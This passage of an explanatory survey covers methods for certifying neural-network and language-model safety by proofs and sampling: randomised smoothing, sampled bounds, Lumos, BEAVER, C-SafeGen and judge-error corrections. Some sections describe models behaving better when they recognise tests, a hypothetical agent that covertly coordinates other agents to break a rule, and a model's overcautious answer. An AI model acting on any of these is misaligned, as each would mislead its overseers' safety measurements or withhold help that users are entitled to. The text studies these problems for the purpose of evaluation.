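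Hedayatnia and colleagues used only 10,000 samples per image, so for a certificate at radius 3 with σ = 1, at most three noisy copies can receive a different label. They also tested only 100 images. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 64 successes out of 100 is about 54% to 73%, and their lead of five percentage points over an earlier smoothing method at that radius amounts to five images.

Certified accuracy is therefore a sampling estimate, so it depends on D. Each certificate covers every small change to one test image, while certified accuracy describes images from the same source as the test set. A photograph from a new camera is usually much farther than 3 from every test image, so g needs a new certificate for it. Brau and colleagues stress that even that certificate would show only that the label is stable, and the label could still be wrong.

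## Can sampling and proof be combined?

Randomised smoothing combines sampling with a theorem, but it certifies a modified classifier. Other methods combine sampling and proof for the original network. They differ in what they sample and what they prove, which determines where the amount of computation again depends on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

### A robustness check at every sample

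A verifier's robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) extend such local results to a whole input distribution D. They draw images from D and run a local check on each to find its *robustness radius*, the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They also record the network's score for its chosen label, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the network is more confident.

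Each image then becomes a point in a plane, with its radius on one axis and its score on the other. The aim is to show that among inputs with a score of at least s, hardly any have a radius below r. Exceptions to this claim fall in one quadrant of the plane. The zero-failure bound applies to a single quadrant chosen in advance. If none of about 53,000 images falls in that quadrant, we can say with 99.5% confidence that the probability of an image falling there is below 0.0001.

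To choose r and s after seeing the results, the tester needs a sample that hits every quadrant whose probability is at least some b, here 0.0001. Such a sample is an *ε-net*, and the number of images it takes depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the quadrants, which is 2. (Given any three points, take the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest score. Every quadrant of this kind that contains both also contains the third, so quadrants can't separate three points in all possible ways.) A random sample of n images is an ε-net with probability at least 1−δ if

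n ≥ 2/(b·ln 2) · [ln(1/δ) + 2·ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nb/8))].

The 2 in front of ln(2n) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For b = 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the smallest such n is 989,534, about 19 times the number for one quadrant. Blohm and colleagues allow another 0.005 of error probability for estimating how common high scores are. If at least 1% of all inputs have a score of s or more, then fewer than 0.0001/0.01 = 1% of those inputs have a radius below r. With 99% confidence, this holds for every such pair r and s for which no sampled image has both a score of s or more and a radius below r.

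Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, a paper on verifying object detectors, list this method among "dimension-dependent" ones that are infeasible for large inputs and outputs. For the number of samples, that is wrong. The formula contains no input dimension, number of classes or network size, because the plane has two axes for every classifier. The label would fit a different use of ε-nets, to cover boxes in a space with d coordinates, since boxes have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 2d. What does depend on size is the cost of each local check, as the running times show:

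| Network | Parameters | Local check | Images checked | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 39,000 | bound propagation | 31,635 | 8 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.7 million | bound propagation | 31,635 | 245 |
| ResNet20, photographs | 272,000 | attack | 989,534 | 5–133 |
| VGG11, photographs | 9.5 million | attack | 989,534 | 39–308 |

The choice of check also changes the claim. Bound propagation may underestimate the radius but never overestimates it, so the claim remains valid for the true radius. An attack gives the distance to the nearest violation it found, but a closer one may exist. The result for the two photograph classifiers is therefore a claim about what this attack can do. A complete verifier would give exact radii, but Blohm and colleagues left theirs out of the main experiments because it took too much computation.

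Even with a perfect check, the guarantee holds on average over D, not for each individual input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this a marginal guarantee. It is also sensitive to errors in D. If the sampled distribution differs from the real one by at most 0.1 percentage points in the probability of any set, the bound of 1% rises to (0.0001 + 0.001)/(0.01 − 0.001), or about 12%, by Blohm and colleagues' theorem for this case.

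Blohm and colleagues drew nearly a million images for their experiments by adding noise to 10,000 or 12,000 held-out ones, so the certificates strictly cover only noisy copies of those images. On separate test images, 19 of 230 runs appeared to violate the guarantee, well above the 1% that δ allows. They trace most of these apparent violations to particular splits of the data.

### Sampled bounds inside a verifier

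Loose bounds on ReLU inputs force a verifier to split more often. PT-LiRPA (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*) replaces these bounds with sampled ones. It draws random inputs from the region, records the smallest and largest values that reach each neuron, and builds the usual linear bounds from those values.

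The sampled range is never wider than the true one, so the verifier may rule out values that a neuron can take. If both 100s in the added term of the toy network are changed to 1,000s, its narrow bump covers one part in two million of the square, and 350,000 random points miss it 84% of the time. When they miss it, the ReLU that creates the bump receives no positive input at any sampled point, so the verifier marks it as always off and can then "prove" the false claim that f ≤ 0.1.

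The first of PT-LiRPA's two guarantees uses *tolerance limits*, a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. As with the zero-failure bound, 459 random draws are enough to show with 99% confidence that at least 99% of future values will be no smaller than the smallest one drawn. Marzari and colleagues use the same formula for the smallest and largest values together, but that requires 662 draws. The bounds must hold for all m neurons in a network at once, so each neuron's bounds may fail on only a fraction 0.01/m of the region. A network with 2,000 neurons therefore needs about 2.4 million samples per neuron.

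The result is a weak guarantee for the work involved. If the verifier then finds that the specification holds, we can say with 99% confidence that it holds on at least 99% of the region. Testing only the network's output can show the same with 459 runs without a violation. With the 350,000 samples that Marzari and colleagues used, the guarantee for 2,000 neurons would allow exceptions on about 7% of the region. The same number of samples would give no guarantee for one of their benchmark networks, which has 45,000 neurons.

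The second guarantee is meant to cover every input in the region. It uses extreme value theory to estimate how far the true minimum may lie below the smallest sampled value. This correction is proportional to the gap between the two smallest values and grows as the permitted error probability per bound shrinks. It would very probably work for the bump, because the ReLU's input rises steadily towards the bump and the largest sampled values reflect this rise.

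With two bounds per neuron, the confidence for a network of m neurons is 1 − 2m·q, where q is the error probability of each bound. For 2,000 neurons and 99% confidence, q must be 0.0000025. At q = 0.01, Marzari and colleagues measured corrections averaging 8% to 10% of the smallest sampled value. Their formula makes the correction at least 4,000 times larger at the smaller q, which would make the bounds too loose to be useful. They state a network-wide confidence of at least 99%, but these figures make it doubtful that the formula can provide both that confidence and bounds as tight as those they measured.

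Sampling also misses much of a neuron's range when the input has many dimensions. If a first-layer neuron has 784 weights of equal size w and every pixel can vary by up to r, the neuron's input can move by up to 784·w·r in either direction. A uniform random draw typically moves it by only about 16·w·r, because most of the changes cancel, and the largest of 350,000 draws moves it by about 75·w·r. The samples therefore cover about a tenth of the true range, and a 10% correction hardly helps. A verifier can use a formula to compute the exact range in the first layer, but it has no such formula for later layers.

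One check supports the method. Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range of each of a digit classifier's ten outputs for one image, and PT-LiRPA's bounds contained all ten ranges.

They report certified radii up to 3.31 times larger than those of PROVEN, an earlier probabilistic method. The largest improvement was on a photograph classifier, where the average radius over ten images was 0.00874, compared with 0.00264 for PROVEN. On one of the digit classifiers, the improvement was only 0.4%. The PROVEN figures come from its original paper because its code was unavailable. The radii were also up to 3.62 times larger than those of CROWN, an early bound-propagation verifier whose results are proofs.

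They also put the sampled bounds into α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions:

| Benchmark | Instances | Undecided, ordinary bounds | Undecided, sampled bounds | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 16 |
| Two-input lattice networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 92 |
| Photographs with brightness distortion | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 | 409 |
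| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 | 426 |

The ordinary verifier left eight instances undecided, and the sampled version reported that the specification holds in all of them. No proof exists to check these answers against, and a missed extreme value would matter most in these instances.

Liu and colleagues sample at a later point in their work on YOLO, a family of object detectors that propose many boxes per image and then discard overlapping ones. Even basic bound propagation through a detector that takes 640 by 640 colour images may need over 5,000 gigabytes of memory, so they estimate the range of the network's outputs from samples. They then use an optimisation solver to prove that the discarding step keeps a correct box for every output in that range. With 37,000 samples, they can claim with 98% confidence that the detector still finds an object in at least 98% of randomly perturbed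 images. Testing the whole detector directly would support the same claim after 194 runs without a failure. The solver's extra strictness may still be useful in practice, but the stated guarantee doesn't measure it.

### Proven bounds on the violation probability

Branch and bound can also compute p itself, without any sampling error. Boetius and colleagues start with the whole input region and the trivial bounds 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. They bound the output over a box of inputs, which has three possible results:

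- If every input in the box satisfies the specification, the upper bound on p falls by the box's probability.
- If every input violates it, the lower bound rises by that amount.
- Otherwise, the algorithm splits the box and tries again.

For the toy square and the specification "f ≤ −0.1", p is 8/225, or 3.6%. On the left half, the triangle relaxation gives f ≤ x1/6 − 1/6, which is at most −1/6, so the whole half meets the specification and p ≤ 1/2. After more splits, the algorithm reaches the box where x1 is between 0.9375 and 1 and x2 is between −0.5 and 0.5. Both unstable ReLUs are on there, so f = 1.5·x1 − 1.5, which is at least −0.094. Every point in the box violates the specification, so p ≥ 1/64, or 1.6%.

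The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes. Boetius and colleagues split the most probable boxes first and prove that the gap shrinks to zero, provided that inputs on the border between acceptable and violating have probability zero. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have valid bounds. These bounds have no failure probability δ, although the implementation doesn't account for rounding errors.

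The method needs a formula for the probability of any box under D. Such a formula is easy to write for a uniform distribution or for a statistical model of a few personal attributes, but nobody has one for photographs. The computation also grows with the number of inputs, because the undecided boxes lie along the border. With 100 divisions per axis, the gap is about 1%, and a border in d dimensions typically crosses about 100^(d−1) boxes, which is 100 for two inputs and 100 million for five.

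The benchmarks are therefore small. One set tests whether a hiring or credit network favours one group, for example whether its approval rate for a disadvantaged group is at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. These networks have two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons. On the problems that both tools solved, Boetius and colleagues' tool took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the earlier verifier FairSquare. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, it took a mean of 21 seconds, while SpaceScanner's developers had reported 33 minutes for their tool on faster hardware. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder fairness benchmark from census data, with one to eight inputs and up to 10,000 neurons. Their tool solved seven of the eight problems within an hour each, on a desktop computer without a graphics card.

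### A map of the safe regions

A bound on p doesn't show where the violations are. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called ε-ProVe. It splits the input region into boxes, as branch and bound does, but classifies each box by sampling. If all the sampled points satisfy the specification, it lists the box as safe. If all of them violate it, it discards the box. It splits mixed boxes again until they reach a minimum size, the ε in the name.

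Only the statistical theorem about tolerance limits is proven. By this theorem, 459 clean points in a single box give 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box is safe. To make this claim for up to 1,000 boxes at once, the tester needs 1,146 clean points in each. These numbers don't depend on the input dimension, but the number of boxes along the border still grows with the dimension.

The list helps find the parts of the input region where a controller mostly works, but the narrow bump would fit easily inside one of its boxes. On the ACAS Xu networks, Boetius and colleagues report that their proven bounds compare favourably with ε-ProVe's probabilistic ones, so sampling has no clear advantage with so few inputs.

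### Which combinations scale

Two of these methods extend to large networks with many inputs. Liu and colleagues' method works on full-size object detectors because it samples the network's outputs instead of analysing its layers. Its solver can take exponential time in the worst case, but it handles only the boxes that the detector proposes. The method that runs a local check at every sample also extends to large networks, if each check takes little computation. If the check is an attack, the method runs a fixed number of attacks, and no part of the computation grows exponentially. If the check uses bound propagation, the computation is still polynomial and the result rests on proofs, but on a large network the memory may run out or the proven radii may be too small to be useful. If the check uses a complete verifier, each check can take exponential time in the worst case. Even the smaller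 sample of 31,635 images could take 37 days at 100 seconds per image, the limit in the 2026 competition for vision transformers, and many of the checks would end without an answer.

PT-LiRPA makes branch and bound faster on many problems, but its worst case is still exponential because the verifier may have to split every neuron that the samples show to be unstable. Computing proven bounds on p also takes exponential time in the worst case, because the algorithm would determine whether p is zero or merely tiny if it ran for long enough. ε-ProVe's worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs instead of the number of neurons, so it could handle a large network with five inputs but not a small one with 784.

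## What has been certified about language models?

Exact verifiers are far from able to handle language models, so most certificates about these models come from samples of their answers. Before drawing a sample, a tester has to choose a distribution over prompts, a rule for which outputs are harmful, a judge that applies the rule, and what counts as one independent sample. Each choice affects what the certificate means.

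Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. *Lumos* lets a tester write the input distribution D as a short program, which picks connected nodes at random from a graph and inserts their text into a template. In one small example, the nodes are seven questions about obtaining illegal drugs, and the edges join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a path of three different questions and asks them one after another. The graph's eight edges allow only 22 such paths, so a certificate from 1,000 conversations would cover just 22 scripts. (Realistic question graphs have thousands of nodes.)

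The unit in this example is the whole conversation, which passes only if all three answers are safe. The three answers aren't independent, because the model's input for each one includes its earlier answers, so 1,000 conversations give n = 1,000 instead of 3,000. In a test for gender bias, the unit is a pair of prompts that differ only in the words "male" and "female".

If agents can communicate, their failures may not be independent, and the tester may not notice. Suppose a tester runs 100 agents at once, and one finds a way to send messages to the others. If 60 agents follow its plan to break a rule, the tester counts 60 failures, but all 60 came from a single event.

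Models can also detect from the prompts that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in real use, and more samples will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

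### Driving questions

*Lumos* certifies two models that answer questions about images. A driving simulator renders a road scene from the car's point of view, and the judge compares the model's answer with the correct one. The table gives 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of a correct answer, each computed from 200 images.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
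| Does the car have to stop? | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Does the car have to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

The lowest result is for right turns in heavy rain, which *Lumos* presents as a critical safety failure. But the road is always clear in this test, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In the published example, Qwen2-VL advises against the turn because of poor visibility, which is overcautious but hardly dangerous. The stopping question is a better test of safety because a barrier blocks the road in about half of the scenes. Llava's result on that question in clear weather is worse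 than the 50% that a constant answer would get.

Each interval has 95% confidence on its own, but the union bound guarantees only 40% confidence that all twelve are right. Two of the intervals near one half are about 0.12 wide, although a Clopper–Pearson interval from 200 samples should be about 0.14 wide there.

### Why some safety bounds stop at 0.79

*Lumos* also measures how likely a model is to reveal a private email address. Each of ten specifications has the model fill in an address missing from one passage of the company Enron's emails. The program begins each prompt with random instructions, such as never to mention privacy. For each of 50 such prompts, the verifier BEAVER computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer keeps the address private.

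The tester then averages the 50 lower bounds and subtracts a margin for the randomness of the prompts, and averages the upper bounds and adds one. The margin comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which applies to any scores between 0 and 1:

√(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the scores in the sample. *Lumos* splits an error probability of 0.05 between the two ends, so δ is 0.025. If all 50 prompts are perfectly safe, V is zero and the first term disappears, but the second is still 7 × 4.382/147 = 0.2087. The certified safety therefore can't exceed 0.7913. Three of the ten specifications for the model Qwen3-4B have exactly this lower bound.

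The ceiling comes from the choice of inequality and does not depend on the model. The zero-failure bound also holds for scores between 0 and 1 when every score is perfect, and it would give a lower bound of 0.025^(1/50), or 0.929, from the same 50 prompts. To certify a lower bound of 0.99, the Bernstein margin requires perfect scores on 1,024 prompts, while the zero-failure bound requires only 368.

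The headline result is that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This figure is an average over the ten specifications, but only three contribute to it. For each of those three, the probability of keeping the address private is at most 0.2087. For the other seven, the upper bound is 1, which is consistent with no leaks. The average depends on the first three bounds all holding at once, so the union bound gives 92.5% confidence in it, not the stated 95%. Those three bounds are the same without the adversarial instructions, so the result is not evidence that the instructions cause the leaks.

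A certificate also applies only to the method used to choose the model's tokens. With one answer sampled per prompt by the default method, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a safe answer was 0.94 to 0.99. BEAVER's bounds for Qwen3-4B average 0.52 to 0.76, entirely below that range. *Lumos* attributes the difference to the default method, which produces only some of the answers that BEAVER takes into account.

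### A flaw is easier to prove than its absence

A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each branch adds one token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, the tree has about 10^640 leaves, whatever the size of the model.

Nazeri and colleagues search a tiny part of this tree for the harmful answers that make up their lower bound on p. Their judge must count every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful. A blacklist of words meets this condition because later text can't remove a word, but a judge that counts a dangerous instruction as harmless if a warning follows does not.

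The search works as follows:

1. Collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and compute the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups.
2. Starting from the empty answer, extend the partial answer with the highest score. The score is high if the partial answer is probable and the activations point in the harmful direction.
3. If an extension is harmful, add its probability to the lower bound and stop exploring that branch, since everything below it is harmful too.
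4. Use the second half of the budget to extend the most promising partial answers with their most likely tokens.

In principle, the tester can use the same tree to prove an upper bound on p by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But an answer that begins harmlessly can still become harmful, so the search has to follow every harmless answer to its end.

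Suppose that at each of 128 steps the model chooses between one token with probability 90% and another with probability 10%. The most likely answer then has a probability of 0.0000014. Covering half of the total probability takes more than 10^16 complete answers, and proving that p is at most one in a million requires covering all but a millionth of the total probability. But one harmful answer is enough to prove that p is above zero. BEAVER can compute useful upper bounds in the email test because an address is only a few tokens long.

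Nazeri and colleagues tested four prompts on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling produced between 11 and 95 answers per setting, none of them harmful. Its lower bound was therefore always zero, and its 95% upper bounds ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. The tree search found positive lower bounds in 38 of the 40 settings.

The highest lower bound was 1.34·10^−6, for a question about robbing a bank. Sampling gave an upper bound of 0.10 for the same setting, about 75,000 times as high. For one of the prompts about explosives, the model Phi-4 had a lower bound of at most 3·10^−14. The search had found a rare first token after which the model named blacklisted chemicals. A bound this small proves that the model isn't perfectly safe, but a developer who would accept a failure rate of one in a million can't use it to judge whether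 the model meets that standard.

### When the same model filters and judges

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a language model together with a filter. A guard model, trained to recognise unsafe text, checks the answer one claim at a time. If it classifies a claim as unsafe, the filter deletes that claim and the language model writes a new one. The risk of an answer is 1 minus the guard's probability that it is safe, and the certificate is an upper bound on the average risk. The proof bounds only this average, although the theorem is worded as if it covered each individual answer.

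In experiments with prompts designed to break the models' safety training, every filter setting certified for an average risk of 0.10 kept the average risk below that level. The filter took about 7 seconds per answer, while writing ten answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds and gave a higher risk.

Because the guard both filters the answers and scores them, the certificate can't account for harm that the guard misses. Suppose that 20 of every 100 unfiltered answers are harmful, and that the guard misses one of those 20 but never flags a harmless answer. It then lets through 81 answers, one of them harmful, so about 1.2% of the answers users see are harmful, though the guard rates them all as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard, and that new kinds of attack after deployment may undermine it.

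They also claim that the basic filter gives exactly the answers the model would have given, restricted to those the guard approves, but this isn't true in general. Suppose an answer begins with claim A or claim B with equal probability, and the guard accepts both. The next claim passes with probability 10% after A and 90% after B. Among complete answers that the guard would approve, 10% begin with A. The filter rewrites only the second claim, so half of its answers still begin with A. The risk bound doesn't depend on this equivalence, because the tester computes the bound from the filter's actual output.

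### How judge errors change the bound

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for a judge's mistakes instead of trusting its labels. Let h be the judge's hit rate, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the model's true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

a + (h − a)·p

of all answers. Suppose h is 90%, a is 2%, and the tester wants to certify that p is below 1%. A model exactly at that limit has a flag rate of 2.88%, and a model that never fails has a flag rate of 2%. The tester has to tell these two rates apart, and any uncertainty about the false-alarm rate makes that harder.

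In practice, people have to label some answers to measure h and a. Feng and colleagues then certify the model only if the flag rate is below

f − 1.645·√( f(1 − f)/n + t²·h(1 − h)/n₁ + (1 − t)²·a(1 − a)/n₀ ),

where t is the limit on p, f is the flag rate at that limit, n is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people label. The factor 1.645 corresponds to an error probability of 5%.

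With n = 10,000, n₁ = 100 and n₀ = 900, the threshold is 2.07%. A model that never fails would have a flag rate near 2% and would get the certificate only about 56% of the time. Having the judge label more answers would hardly help, because 88% of the variance under the square root comes from the false-alarm rate. The tester would do better to have people label 299 of the model's own answers. If none is harmful, p is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A model that never fails would always pass this test.

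Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which the judge is worth using. If the limit is 1%, the true failure rate is 0.5% and the judge catches 90% of failures, its false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.22%. The condition is much easier to meet when failures are common. With a limit of 25%, as in their simulations, and a true failure rate of 20%, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate helps.

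Rare failures also weaken the guarantee. Feng and colleagues use 100 human labels in their simulations. At a failure rate of 1%, a sample of that size contains no failures 37% of the time, and the tester then can't estimate the hit rate. They say in the abstract that the method controls the error probability for finite samples, but their theorem establishes this only up to terms that shrink with the square root of the sample sizes. They concede that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, a competing method that also combines human and judge labels, was usually better at certifying good models.

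When failures are rare, a tester can remove false alarms by having people check every answer the judge flags. With 30,000 answers and a false-alarm rate of 2%, people would check about 600. If none of those is harmful, the rate of harmful answers that the judge would flag is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Dividing that bound by the judge's hit rate, the share of harmful answers it flags, gives a bound on the rate of all harmful answers, including those it misses.

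If the judge catches 90 of 100 known harmful answers, its hit rate is at least 84% with 95% confidence. The bound on p then rises to 1.2 in 10,000, with 90% confidence overall. Missed failures therefore raise the bound only moderately, provided that the judge catches the model's rare failures as often as the known examples. That assumption is hard to check, because the judge may miss failures of a kind that testers have never seen.

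### Proofs about very small transformers

Proofs that use a transformer's weights exist only for tiny models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers that have a single attention layer and no ReLUs and whose task is to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are only 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is enough to prove its accuracy.

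The aim was to find shorter proofs by understanding how the model works. Its attention layer weights each number based on its value and the last number in the list, and the model has learned to give larger numbers more weight. One proof therefore checks each combination of the last number, the largest number and one other number, and bounds the worst effect the rest of the input could have. This requires only 64³, or 262,144, combinations, and the proven accuracy is still above 90%.

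Shorter proofs replace the model's weight matrices with simple approximations, such as "attention increases with the size of the number", and bound the error of each approximation. This lowers the proven accuracy to roughly 80% and then much lower, although the models' actual accuracy is almost perfect. Gross and colleagues compared 102 such proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. They found that shorter proofs require more understanding of the model, and that a more accurate understanding gives tighter bounds.

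The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no pattern. If a thousand errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but a proof that uses only their size has to allow for a sum as large as 10. Larger models have many more layers in which these errors can build up.

Sampling is a better way to estimate such a model's accuracy if a small error probability is acceptable. With 26,492 random inputs, a tester can estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, without understanding the model. The proofs have no error probability, and they test whether a researcher's explanation of the model accounts for its behaviour.

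Later work extended the approach to networks with nonlinear neurons. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition, where sums wrap around to zero at a fixed limit. They interpreted each ReLU neuron as one rectangle in the approximation of an integral, so that known error formulas for such approximations bound the whole layer. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two permutations of five objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 input pairs. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

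None of these proofs concerns harmful text. The correct output in each task is a mathematical function of the input, so no judge has to decide whether an output is correct.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable or safety-critical systems. They propose a research programme with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

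Certifying an AI system's output doesn't necessarily require a proof about a large network's weights. Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a power grid. A verifier can check the schedule against a model of the grid, and the operator can fall back on a simpler controller if the check fails. The difficulty of the proof then depends on the schedule and the grid model, not on the number of neurons in the AI system.

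Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a system of symbols and not to the physical world. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could derive strong guarantees. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI system helping someone create a dangerous pathogen, depend on these complex processes. Dickson also doubts that advances in AI will make formal verification much more powerful in time to help. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which weakens this point but not the others.

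Ammann (2025), a co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees were always meant to be relative to a world model, which doesn't need to cover the whole world. A model for one application can be enough, and it can be cautious where knowledge is incomplete. Engineers already use simplified models to design bridges and aircraft.

This reply works best where the world model is reliable and the system can affect the world only through actions that the verifier has checked. An error in the world model limits the guarantee just as a shift in the input distribution limits a sampling bound.

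Dickson's objection is hard to answer for a chatbot's free text, because whether the text leads to harm depends on what the reader knows and does, which no existing world model covers. *Lumos* argues that statistical certification from samples offers the strongest guarantees available for deployed language models, since isolated failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts.

Proofs are more promising for program code. A language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and a small checker can confirm the proof without analyzing the model. The user then has a worst-case guarantee for that program, even if the next program the model writes is wrong.
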